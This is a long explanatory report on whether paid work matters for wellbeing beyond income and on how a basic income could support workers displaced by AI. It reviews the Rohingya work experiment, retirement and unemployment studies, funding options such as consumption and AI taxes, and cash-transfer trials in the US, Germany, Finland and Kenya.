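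Jahoda later argued that a job gives people five benefits besides pay, whether or not they took the job for them: time structure, social contact, shared purpose, status and regular activity. A cashier, for example, has to be at the shop by nine, talks to customers and colleagues, helps keep the town supplied with food, can tell people what she does, and stays busy.

The psychologist David Fryer objected that unemployment harms people mainly by leaving them short of money, which stops them from planning and controlling their lives. Marienthal can't settle this, because the villagers lost their jobs and wages at the same time. Chan and colleagues describe a survey of unemployed Australians that supports both sides. Financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing, but status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, while social contact and regular activity did not. In Europe, unemployed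 people don't necessarily see less of their friends and families than employed people do. They often drop out of clubs and outings because they can't afford them, a problem that money could solve.

### An experiment with work and cash

Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work and money by experiment. They recruited 745 Rohingya refugees from Myanmar who were living in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally take formal jobs. The researchers chose five people in each of 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned every block to one of three groups for eight weeks:

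| Group | Blocks | What people did | Average weekly pay | Change in wellbeing index, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | Answered a short weekly survey | 50 taka ($0.60) | – |
| Cash | 33 | Answered the same survey | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Work | 83 | Answered the survey and worked three days a week | 450 taka ($5.30) | +0.21 |

The workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours in total. The index combined standardised measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, sense of control, sociability, self-worth and stability. The work and cash groups received the same amount of money, so the difference of 0.15 between their scores is an estimate of the effect of the work itself.

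Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations. For comparison, refugees who had lost a close friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar had depression scores 0.26 standard deviations worse than those who had not. Contrary to the general pattern, life satisfaction rose significantly with cash as well as with work.

At the end of the study, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work. About 70 percent were willing to do it for nothing. More than half chose the unpaid week over 200 taka for answering a brief survey, although 200 taka was about as much as the average refugee had in savings.

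The clearest explanation for the benefit was self-worth within the family. Men who worked rated their value to their families higher than before, while men who received only cash rated it slightly lower. Women rated theirs higher in both groups. Hussam and colleagues found little evidence that having company or a more structured day explained the effect. For example, giving some workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference to their wellbeing. However, they could not rule out either explanation.

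This is strong evidence that cash does not replace everything a job provides, even for very poor people. But the job was part-time and clerical, with an undemanding employer, and the refugees had very little else to do. Two months of payments also could not relieve long-term worries about money, so a permanent income might do more for wellbeing.

### How few hours are enough

People may need only a little paid work to gain its psychological benefits. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues used surveys of about 85,000 people in the United Kingdom from 2009 to 2018 to examine how individuals' mental health changed when their working hours changed.

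| Change in mental health after unemployment | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Working up to 8 hours a week | +1.11 | +0.93 |
| Working 36–40 hours a week | +1.78 | +1.16 |

Working eight hours or less a week therefore brought men about 60 percent of the gain from a full-time job and women about 80 percent. The estimates for short hours are imprecise, particularly for men. Men who had been neither working nor looking for work gained clearly only when they worked more than 32 hours, and women's life satisfaction hardly changed at most levels of hours.

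Kamerāde and colleagues would rather share out work than pay a basic income to people without jobs. Splitting one 40-hour job into eight-hour weeks would give five people some of the benefits of work. But their estimates adjust for household income, so they leave out the harm of living on one day's pay a week. A cashier earning the US median wage for that job would make about $126 for eight hours. Such short hours could work only if people also had another income or were paid much more per hour.

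Wang, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2019) that jobs where workers are treated disrespectfully or have insecure contracts don't bring the same benefits.

### People who already live without ordinary jobs

Chan and colleagues reviewed research on several groups of people who don't work, don't need to work, or have state-provided jobs. None of these groups is in quite the same position as people displaced by machines.

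| Group | Main findings | How they differ from displaced workers |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | Similar daily moods to employed people, but lower life satisfaction and worse health | They are the closest match, but many can expect to find similar jobs again |
| Retirees | Over 90 percent satisfied with their lives in large US surveys | Most chose to stop, and others think they have earned it |
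| Lottery winners | 85 to 89 percent keep working | They can keep both the prize and the job |
| Citizens of Gulf states | State employees are happier than private-sector workers | They have jobs, with good pay and light workloads |
| Financially dependent spouses | Wellbeing depends on whether they want to be at home | They rely on one person, and many care for children |

Unemployment can severely harm people even in a country with generous benefits. In Denmark, people who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79 percent higher risk of death that year, and the risk was still 11 percent higher 20 years later. But retirees show that people can live well without paid work, and few would say that a pensioner lacks dignity because she has no job.

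Chan and colleagues argue that the main difference is choice. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees feel that they were forced to stop working, and their wellbeing suffers much as it does among unemployed people. Among mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job coped worst, followed by those who worked mainly for the money but wanted to be at home. People who chose not to work can also lose that choice later. Wives who gave up paid work for their families often have low earnings if the marriage ends. When couples divorce after the age of 50, women's standard of living falls by an average of 45 percent, compared with 21 percent for men.

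Lottery winners are a useful test of Cholbi's argument because they have more choice than almost anyone about whether to work. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which might yield $16,000 a year, so many winners still needed a wage. But American winners who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. Most workers in Jacobs's survey said they would quit if they could keep their full pay, but that hypothetical offer required them to leave their jobs. Lottery winners could instead cut their hours or take unpaid leave, and many did. Cholbi could reply that winners have spent their lives learning to value work. That may be true, but if he says that both people who need to work and people who don't have been conditioned to value it, it is hard to see what evidence would count against him.

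Chan and colleagues' second factor is whether people have substitutes for the hidden benefits of work. Older people who volunteer for as little as an hour a week tend to have better wellbeing, particularly if they feel appreciated. Retirement slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, but often increases it among people of lower social status and those who had physically demanding jobs with little control. A worn-out warehouse worker may find more purpose in almost anything she chooses to do than she did in her old job.

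The third factor is a society's norms and safety nets. Unemployment harms wellbeing more in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone should work. More generous unemployment benefits in American states reduce the effect of unemployment on suicide risk, so money matters even where stigma causes much of the harm.

### Feeling better at retirement age

Striking evidence about norms comes from people who go straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. They remain without a job, and their income and daily routine hardly change. In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011) studied such people using German survey data from 1984 to 2009.

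Their theory is that wellbeing has two parts. One depends on what a person consumes and how much leisure she has, and the other on whether she lives up to what is expected of people like her. An unemployed woman of 60 falls short because people of working age are expected to have jobs. When she retires, that expectation no longer applies to her, so she should feel better although nothing else has changed. Someone who retires from a job met expectations before and still does, so her satisfaction should stay about the same.

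The results fit the theory. On VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, the three report that an average long-term unemployed man with a partner became about 0.3 points more satisfied with his life, on a 0-to-10 scale, when he retired. If he had been looking for work, the rise was nearly 0.7 points. By comparison, getting married raises satisfaction by about 0.2 points. Satisfaction hardly changed for people who retired from jobs, while those who had been unemployed returned to the level they reported before losing their last job.

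This recovery would be hard to explain if all five of Jahoda's benefits were essential, because retirement improves a jobless person's status but doesn't give her a timetable, colleagues, a shared project or regular activity. The refugee experiment also suggested that status matters, in that case status within the family.

But relief from a social norm is not the only possible explanation. In a summary of the research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014), the journalist Catherine Rampell suggested that "it is hope that keeps people unhappy while unemployed". A man who stops applying for jobs no longer receives rejections. His pension may be no larger than his unemployment benefit, but it is more secure, and he usually doesn't have to prove that he is looking for work. These changes would help active job-seekers most, as would relief from the norm.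 The study also included only people who did not intend to return to full-time work, so it can't show how someone would feel if forced to retire.

How much of this relief a basic income could bring depends on which explanation is right. If the relief comes from no longer having to apply for jobs or meet conditions for benefits, an unconditional payment could bring some of it to people of any age. If it comes from no longer being expected to work, a payment would do less, because the neighbours of a jobless 40-year-old might still expect her to find a job.

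### If most people had no job

Expectations might change if joblessness became normal. A British study in Chan and colleagues' review found that unemployment did less harm to people whose partner was also out of work, or who lived in a region where many others of their sex were unemployed. Better job prospects are unlikely to explain the difference, because these people should have found it harder to get another job.

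Being out of work alongside one's neighbours may not be enough to protect people from the effects of joblessness. In Marienthal, most families were out of work, and many people still lost interest in things they used to enjoy. In the refugee camps, only 11 percent of the sample had worked in the previous month, yet a simple job improved people's wellbeing. But both communities were poor and neither had chosen to be without work, so we can't tell from them how people would live if they had plenty of money and had grown up without expecting to need a job.

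Retirees' high satisfaction may not carry over to a society with little paid work either, because it may depend on other people having jobs. Retirees can also see their leisure as a reward for decades of work, which someone who had never worked could not do. The benefits of a few hours' work may also depend partly on norms. In Britain today, a person who works eight hours a week can say that she is employed, but this might mean little if hardly anyone else were.

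Choice and money seem more likely to remain important. Someone who cannot pay her rent will worry about it whether or not her neighbours have jobs, and a payment that the government could withdraw at any time would leave her dependent on the government. Chan and colleagues point to the Gulf states, where citizens had come to rely on the government and authorities often repressed protests against subsidy cuts. Volunteering could still give people a purpose, but only if there were things left for them to do, the problem that led Danaher to games.

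If automation removes some jobs but most people still work, the expectation that everyone should work will probably survive. A displaced cashier whose neighbours still go to work would be much like unemployed people today, so evidence about unemployed people is a better guide to her life than evidence about pensioners or lottery winners. People who keep their jobs may also feel worse, since high unemployment around them can make them fear losing their jobs or stay in ones they dislike.

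## How a basic income would work as a floor

A displaced cashier needs money for rent whatever else she has lost, and a basic income would pay her some of it without asking why she is out of work. The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the international association that published Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), defines a basic income as regular, unconditional cash paid to every individual. Several other schemes share some of these features:

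| Scheme | Who receives it | What they have to show | What happens when they earn more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Every individual | Nothing | The payment stays the same, though taxes take some of it back |
| Negative income tax | People whose income is below a set level | Their income | The payment shrinks gradually |
| Targeted guaranteed income | A chosen group, such as a city's poorer residents | That they belong to the group | The payment usually stays the same until the scheme ends |
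| Unemployment insurance | People who have lost a job | A record of past work and, usually, a search for a new job | The payment shrinks or stops |

The American economist Milton Friedman popularised the negative income tax in 1962. Most American trials of "basic income" have instead tested a targeted guaranteed income, giving money only to a selected group.

### Why it might suit a transition

A basic income would reach people harmed by automation without having to identify them, whereas a programme for people who lose their jobs to machines would have to decide who qualifies. Until 2022 the United States ran a similar programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition, and the Labor Department first had to certify that trade had contributed to the layoffs. Automation would be harder to certify. When a warehouse doesn't replace the people who leave, a job seeker can't show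 that she would have got one of the missing jobs. A home care aide whose pay falls because displaced clerks are applying for the same work has also lost money to automation, even though her own job hasn't been automated.

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune (2026) that people with short or broken work records can't rely on unemployment insurance because it depends on having worked before. She considers a basic income a pragmatic response because nobody knows how many people AI will put out of work, or for how long.

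A basic income also continues when work is irregular. Fast-food workers in Los Angeles earned about $260 less in their quietest week of the month than in their busiest. A payment of $1,000 a month comes to $231 a week, which wouldn't smooth out their income, but they would still get it in quiet weeks. A benefit based on last month's earnings can shrink after a good month, when the worker's hours have already been cut.

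Means-tested benefits can also discourage people from working more. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, describes this as a central criticism of Germany's citizens' benefit, which shrinks as recipients earn more. If a benefit falls by 70 cents for every extra dollar earned, a cashier who takes on a $100 shift gains only $30. But a basic income would not satisfy all the German scheme's critics. In a survey OSW cites, 68 percent agreed that the benefit gave unemployed people too little incentive to look for a job, and a basic income would not require them to look at all.

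### What it would cost

Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 270 million American adults would have a gross cost of roughly $3.2 trillion a year. Total federal spending in 2025 was about $7 trillion. The net cost would be lower because most people would pay back part or all of the money in tax.

Imagine a country with two households of one adult each. A part-time cashier earns $20,000 and a manager earns $100,000. The government pays each of them $12,000 and covers the cost with a new 20 percent tax on earnings:

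| | Cashier | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| Basic income | +$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| New tax | −$4,000 | −$20,000 |
| Change in income | +$8,000 | −$8,000 |

The gross cost is $24,000, but only $8,000 moves from one household to the other. In general, a person's gain is

G − t × Y

where G is the payment, t is the new tax rate and Y is her earnings. Here anyone who earns less than $60,000 gains and anyone who earns more loses. A negative income tax could produce exactly the same result by paying the cashier $8,000 and charging the manager $8,000. The government would handle much less money, but it would have to know the cashier's income before it could pay her.

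Supporters who mention only the net cost leave out the effect of the tax rate. Both people in the example pay 20 cents more in tax on every extra dollar they earn, so both have less reason to work longer. Critics often object that helping only the poor would be far cheaper. Paying the same $12,000 to the poorest fifth of adults would cost about $650 billion. But the government would then have to withdraw the money as people earned more, and the faster it did so, the less those people would gain from working. A basic income reduces the gain from working by a smaller amount, but for many more people.

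A payment of $1,000 a month is not enough to lift everyone out of poverty. The federal poverty guideline for 2026 is about $16,000 a year for someone living alone, so the payment would cover three-quarters of it. Two parents with two children would receive $24,000, against a guideline of about $33,000. A single parent with two children would receive less than half of the guideline of about $27,000 for her family, because the payment goes only to adults. Raising each adult's payment to the guideline for one person would increase the gross cost to about $4.3 trillion a year.

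Who gains from a basic income also depends on which benefits it replaces. A disabled man who already receives $1,000 a month in benefits would gain nothing if he had to exchange them for a basic income of the same amount.

### Refusing a bad job

A basic income would affect pay by changing the lowest wage people will accept (their reservation wage). Suppose a laid-off clerk has used up her savings and unemployment benefits and needs $1,800 a month for rent and food. Her only offer is 120 hours a month of night cleaning at $15 an hour, which pays exactly $1,800. She has to take it even if she dislikes it. With a basic income of $1,000, she needs only $800 more, which she could earn in about 50 hours at a cashier's median wage. She can hold out longer for something better, and the cleaning company may have to offer more.

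The payment also lets her accept some jobs she previously had to refuse. Suppose a bookshop she loves offers her 80 hours a month at $10 an hour. She couldn't have lived on $800, but she can live on the $1,800 she would have with the payment. The bookshop might therefore find staff at lower wages than before.

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, a leading defender of basic income, expects both effects. He argues that people would find it easier to accept attractive jobs that pay little and to refuse unpleasant ones, so employers would have to pay more for unpleasant work or improve it. The philosopher Karl Widerquist bases his case for basic income on this power to refuse. In *Independence, Propertylessness, and Basic Income* (2013), he argues that a person is free only if she can afford not to work for anyone else. By that standard, $1,000 a month is too little for most Americans.

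In a Guardian article reprinted by Basic Income Today as *AI is coming for our jobs!*, Widerquist also predicts that people who lose office jobs to AI will likely "start crowding the lower-income professions" and drive down their pay. A basic income could relieve some of this pressure if people chose to work less. In the earlier example, 10 percent more workers entering home care cut aides' pay from $17.21 to $15.49 an hour. If a basic income led every aide to work 4 percent fewer hours, total hours would rise by only 5.6 percent and pay would fall to about $16.25, avoiding nearly half of the pay cut.

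### The Speenhamland objection

Opponents have long argued that employers would pay less if the state supported their workers. Their usual example is Speenhamland in southern England, where magistrates agreed in 1795, when bread was expensive, to top up the wages of the poor. When a standard loaf cost a shilling, a labourer with a wife and two children was entitled to seven shillings and sixpence a week. If a farmer cut his wage from six shillings to five, the parish increased its payment from one shilling and sixpence to two shillings and sixpence. The labourer's income stayed the same, so he had no reason to resist the cut.

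Unlike a wage top-up, a basic income doesn't rise when wages fall. If an employer cuts a cleaner's pay by $50 a week, she loses the full $50, and the basic income makes it easier for her to quit. The Speenhamland system topped up wages, so it is a better argument against wage top-ups than against a basic income. It is also uncertain whether the system lowered wages. In 1834, a royal commission blamed such allowances for low rural wages, but the economist Mark Blaug argued in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963) that they were mostly a response to wages that were already low.

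A simulation in Jesse Rothstein's *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?* (2010) supports the distinction. It compared two ways of spending a dollar on low earners. A tax credit that goes only to people with jobs draws more of them into work, which pushes wages down, so their incomes rise by 73 cents. A negative income tax lets people work less, which pushes wages up, so their incomes rise by $1.39. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how strongly workers and employers respond to pay.

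Employers could still pay less under a basic income in some circumstances. A payment of $200 a month would be too small to let the clerk refuse the cleaning job, but it could make a badly paid part-time job just worth taking. If enough people wanted that job, its pay would fall. A government might also use the basic income as a reason to abolish the minimum wage, removing the legal limit on how far pay could drop. Workers therefore have the most power to refuse a job when the payment is large, the work is unpleasant and the minimum wage remains in place.

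The argument that a basic income gives workers more bargaining power depends on employers needing people, because a threat to quit gives workers little leverage when software could do the job for less. The argument is therefore weakest in the situation that worries supporters most, when machines can replace nearly everyone. A basic income would still keep people from destitution, but it would do little to raise their wages.

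### Paying for it when wages shrink

Most rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. If automation shifts income from workers to the owners of machines, that revenue falls while more people need support. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, shows that as labour's share of income approaches zero, so does the maximum share of output that a government can raise by taxing labour.

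A $3.2 trillion basic income would cost roughly a tenth of US output. If the government paid for it entirely by taxing labour income, and nobody worked less as a result, it would need these rates in addition to existing taxes:

| Labour's share of output | Extra tax on labour income |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 10% | 100% |

Economic growth would help. If output doubled and the payment stayed at $1,000, each rate would halve.

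Korinek and Lockwood would shift the main tax burden to consumption, for example through a value-added tax. Someone who lives on AI shares and never earns a wage still pays when she buys a car or a holiday. A constant consumption tax also takes the same share whether she spends her money now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. It takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, but paying the same basic income to everyone can more than make up for this. But the tax also raises prices. If shops passed on a new 20 percent tax in full, $1,000 would buy what $833 bought before.

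Korinek and Lockwood also favour heavy taxes on economic rents, meaning returns above what investors need to make an investment worthwhile. Suppose investors would build a data centre if they expected to earn $80 million a year, and it earns $200 million. The government could tax the other $120 million heavily, and the investors would still have built it. But a high return may be the reward for taking a risk that ruined other investors, and Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that tax authorities can't easily distinguish such rewards from rents.

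Korinek and Lockwood would not yet use the popular taxes on robots or computing power, because these make productive investment more expensive. They would tax a person who pays for a chatbot, but not a supermarket that uses the same model to manage its stock. Taxing AI capital itself would make sense much later, if AI systems used a growing share of resources for things that never reached human consumers. In a simple version of their model, the best rate would then be about 4 percent of that capital a year.

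Other researchers disagree about how soon to tax AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which is also when crowding would begin. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that sceptics consider robot taxes hard to define, administer and justify. A self-checkout stand is a difficult case, because it replaces part of a cashier's job but customers do the scanning. The model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) implies that paying out the tax revenue equally to everyone reduces inequality more than using it to subsidise labour.

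An AI tax would also slow the adoption of AI. Marinescu sees this as an advantage because companies would lay off fewer people at once (Allwork.Space, 2026). In *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer*, Kipper's (2026) article for the German broadcaster ntv, the experts interviewed see the slowdown as a threat to medium-sized companies and to Germany's competitiveness. They also argue that an AI tax misses the real cause of the welfare state's financial problems. Both sides could be right about the effect, because a tax that delays layoffs also delays the productivity gains that would make a basic income easier to afford.

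### Whether a temporary floor could end

If automation causes hardship for only a decade or two, a basic income might not need to be permanent. Governments can withdraw popular cash payments. In 2021 the United States temporarily expanded its child tax credit and paid part of it monthly to most families with children. Congress let the expansion expire at the end of the year, and child poverty rose from 5.2 percent in 2021 to 12.4 percent in 2022. This suggests that a temporary basic income is more likely to end too early than to become permanent, although a payment to every voter might be harder to stop.

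Congress could instead tie the payment to a measure of the labour market and reduce it as jobs recovered. The unemployment rate would be a poor choice, because it falls when people give up looking for work. Congress could also reduce the payment's value less visibly by leaving it at $1,000 as prices rose. With inflation of 3 percent a year, it would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years.

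A temporary payment also gives workers less power to refuse bad jobs. A cleaner who knows that it will end in 18 months may keep a job she hates because she can't be sure of finding another one later. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that campaigns for basic income, wants people to have a secure income before a labour market crisis begins, according to Mureithi's *AI, the Future of Work* (2026). Governments would then not have to design a new system in an emergency, but they would have to raise the money while most people still had jobs.

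### What AI leaders and German ministers propose

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treats a basic income as a later step. Amodei first recommends measures to slow job losses, such as tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he thinks a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income, but he does not say which companies he means or how much people would receive. He also considers meaning and purpose "ultimately more important" than money, and doubts that policy can provide them directly.

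According to Knight, Sam Altman of OpenAI told The Atlantic in May 2026 that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments are enough. He now favours giving people a share in AI's computing power or in a public wealth fund. Elon Musk goes further and predicts "universal high income". Knight quotes him as expecting work to become optional in less than 20 years and poverty to disappear. The remarks Knight quotes don't specify an amount or a source of funding.

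All three lead companies that could profit from automation. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, supports a basic income but warns that it could help powerful companies win public acceptance of the disruption while keeping ownership of the gains. These concerns are a reason to examine how each proposal would raise its money, but they are not evidence that the payments would fail.

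Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. By October he had dropped the term as too loaded but still wanted to examine the idea closely, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. He also proposed taxing very high AI revenue to fund retraining and rebuild the labour market, but did not promise to use the money for a basic income.

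Chancellor Friedrich Merz was more cautious. When a journalist asked him about a basic income at a government summit on 2 November, he said he had always been reserved about it and saw its many disadvantages. But he added that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about many of these questions in the coming years. *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze*, in the Walsroder Zeitung, calls this a hint of sympathy in its headline, which is a generous reading because Merz made no commitment.

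German forecasts do not suggest an immediate need for a basic income. Mureithi reports that Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and thinks a similar number of new ones may appear. That is about 53,000 lost jobs a year in a country with about 46 million workers. If she is right, retraining and temporary support could be enough for most of those affected.

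Another of Wildberger's reservations, which he expressed in March, is that people need purposeful activity and "can't simply stay at home watching videos endlessly without going mad", according to osna.fm. A government that shared this fear could make its payments conditional on work. Research by Korinek and Juelfs, cited by Korinek and Lockwood, found that if labour lost most of its economic value, such a condition would be desirable only if work benefited people in ways they failed to take into account. The refugees in Bangladesh who offered to work an extra week without pay evidently recognised those benefits and didn't need to be required to work.

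## What cash payment trials have found

Wildberger fears that people with a basic income would sit at home watching videos. Researchers test the factual part of this fear by holding a lottery, paying the winners every month, and comparing them with similar people who didn't win. Because the winners are chosen at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck is probably an effect of the payments.

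Much of the evidence comes from four trials and one long-running dividend:

| Programme | Who received money | Payment | Compared with | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | 2,000 similar adults on $50 a month | Employment 4.1 percentage points lower, 1.3 fewer hours a week |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 adults living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | 1,580 similar adults | No change in employment, 1.3 fewer hours a week |
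| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | Unemployed people on ordinary benefits | No significant change in the first year |
| Kenya, since 2018 | All adults in 195 villages | About $22.50 a month for two or 12 years, or about $500 at once | 100 other villages | Same amount of work, but more of it self-employed |
| Alaska, since 1982 | All residents | A yearly dividend ($1,606 in 2019) | A weighted mix of other states | No change in employment, more part-time work |

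None of these programmes chose people because they had lost their work to automation, so the results are an imperfect guide to how displaced workers would respond.

### The trial in Texas and Illinois

The non-profit OpenResearch led the research on the American trial. Participants were between 21 and 40, with household incomes averaging about $29,900, and 58 percent had a job at the start. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, updated January 2026) reports that recipients earned about $1,800 a year, or 5 percent, less than the comparison group. Recipients' partners cut their working hours by about as much as the recipients did. For each extra dollar of cash, a household's other income fell by about 28 cents, so the extra $950 a month raised its total income by about $680.

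Recipients spent much of the extra time on leisure. The study's results ruled out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or looking for work. This gives Wildberger's fear some support, but recipients worked only 1.3 hours a week less on average, from a working week of about 30 hours. Most of the reduction came from people who left a job or went longer without one, perhaps because low-paid jobs give workers little say over their hours. The government lost only about four cents in tax for each dollar of cash.

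The money relieved hardship less than one might expect. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found large improvements in stress and food security in the first year. By the second year, recipients' mental health was no better than the comparison group's, and by the end of the trial they were no better able to meet their food needs. They used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health did not improve. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' credit scores rose, but they were just as likely as the comparison group to fall behind on debts or go bankrupt.

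People may have got used to the higher income. Inflation also reduced the payments' value, but not by enough to explain why the benefits disappeared. US consumer prices rose by about 18 percent over the three years, so the last payment bought what $850 had bought at the start.

These results are weak evidence against the claim that a basic income would prevent destitution, because most participants already had some income, and someone who has lost her only wage has more to gain. The organisers also left out people in subsidised housing and people on disability benefits. Ryan Dwyer and colleagues gave 50 homeless people in Vancouver a single payment of 7,500 Canadian dollars. They report in *Unconditional Cash Transfers Reduce Homelessness* (2023) that recipients spent 99 fewer days homeless over the following year than a comparison group. But they had screened out people with severe addictions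 or mental illness, who might have benefited less.

### Whether recipients found better jobs

Supporters expect a basic income to let people hold out for a better job. American recipients' spells without work lasted 0.8 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.8 months. Recipients were more likely to be applying for jobs, but sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months, compared with an average of 5.5. This could be because they had become choosier.

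Vivalt and colleagues compared 35 features of people's jobs, including pay, training, stability and day-to-day treatment, and found no overall improvement in recipients' jobs. Recipients' hourly wages were 13 cents lower on average, and the study could rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Recipients also reported slightly more last-minute shift cancellations, though that may be due to chance.

Other members of recipients' households did not advance at work either. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman et al., 2026) found that recipients' partners were less likely to be promoted or move to a better job. Other household members were more likely to be in education or training, which could help them later.

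The payment may have been too small to make much difference. The average household had three members, and households in the comparison group spent about $4,200 a month, so $1,000 could not replace a wage for long. Waiting for a better job also helps only if better jobs exist, and a cashier with no further training may only be able to get jobs much like her last one.

More importantly, a trial like this tests whether one worker can find a better employer, not whether employers would improve their jobs if all their workers could afford to leave. A supermarket has no reason to raise wages when one applicant in a thousand has an extra $1,000 a month. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that people will find better jobs if they can search for longer, but it doesn't show whether a universal payment would increase workers' bargaining power.

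There is also little sign that employers would take advantage of a basic income to pay less. In the German trial, recipients were about as willing as before to accept a pay cut rather than quit, according to Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a research brief by two economists, one of whom worked on the trial. But this evidence too comes from a small group of recipients whose employers had no reason to change their pay policies.

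### Why results on work differ

In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found that recipients' reported working hours in the German trial fell by about 1.3 a week, the same as in Texas and Illinois. Employment did not change, but with only 107 recipients the estimate could be wrong by five percentage points in either direction, so it can't rule out a fall as large as the American one. The trial therefore doesn't prove that people work as much when they receive a basic income, though it is often cited as proof of this.

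There are also good reasons why fewer Germans would stop working. None of them was unemployed at the start, whereas 42 percent of the Americans had no job. It is easier to put off taking a job than to give one up. German law also lets many employees reduce their hours without changing employer. About 3 percent of the German recipients switched to part-time work, although this could be due to chance.

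Finland tested a different change, replacing basic unemployment benefit with an unconditional payment of the same size. Recipients were no richer while out of work, but they kept the €560 if they found a job, and they no longer had to look for one. *Removing Welfare Traps* (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, 2022) found that recipients worked about as many days in the first year as people on ordinary benefits. Making work pay better while removing the duty to search therefore had little overall effect on employment that year.

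In the second year of Finland's basic income trial, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group. But the government had just introduced stricter rules for people on ordinary benefits, so the basic income may not have caused the difference. Recipients also reported higher life satisfaction and less mental strain, although only 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the comparison group answered the survey.

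The size and duration of the payments matter too. In Texas and Illinois, the effect on work grew in the second and third years, so a one-year trial would have missed much of it. Vivalt and colleagues contrast their results with those of Baby's First Years, a trial that gave low-income American mothers $333 a month, a third of what the Texas and Illinois trial paid, and found no effect on their employment.

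Results can also depend on how researchers measure work. The American recipients were 2.3 percentage points less likely to have a job according to surveys, but 6.6 points less likely according to employers' reports to the state. The 4.1-point figure combines the two sources. Employers' reports leave out some contract and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs. Trials that rely on surveys alone may therefore understate the effect.

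In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly pays every adult in the villages it selected. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues, in *Universal Basic Income* (2023), found that after about two years people were working as much as before, but had moved from wage jobs into their own businesses. Poor villagers often can't borrow, so a cash payment may be their only way to stock a shop. The American recipients also became more interested in starting a business, but the number who did so didn't clearly increase. A displaced American cashier would have to compete with supermarkets and online sellers, so the Kenyan result may be a poor guide to her prospects.

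### Why the Germans felt better for longer

The German recipients reported large improvements in mental health, life satisfaction and sense of purpose, and a substantial part of these gains lasted after the payments stopped. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity links these gains to a greater sense of control over life. Recipients also slept more and spent more time with friends. They saved about a third of the money, according to *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* by Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, whereas the Americans saved almost nothing.

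The brief suggests that the German payments did more good because they were generous and predictable. Both trials promised three years of money, so predictability is unlikely to explain much of the difference in results. Generosity is a more convincing explanation. A German recipient living alone had €1,200 a month, while $1,000 shared by a household of three comes to about $330 each.

But the German recipients knew they were in a well-known experiment. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* says about 140,000 private donors funded it. Some recipients may have wanted the trial to succeed and overstated their happiness, which researchers can't check against official records as they can employment. Most recipients also kept their jobs, so the trial is good evidence that cash can improve the lives of people in work, but it can't show that cash gives people without work a sense of purpose.

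### What small pilots add

American cities have run many smaller programmes, which campaigners often cite as evidence that cash helps people work more. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, a group that supports guaranteed income, reviews more than 40 of these programmes and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It draws on randomised trials but also on weaker designs and participants' own accounts.

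In surveys from the Texas and Illinois trial, about 58 percent of recipients had a job before the payments began and about 72 percent had one while receiving them. Employment in the comparison group rose more, from 59 to 74 percent, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Without that group, the rise among recipients could have been mistaken for an effect of the cash.

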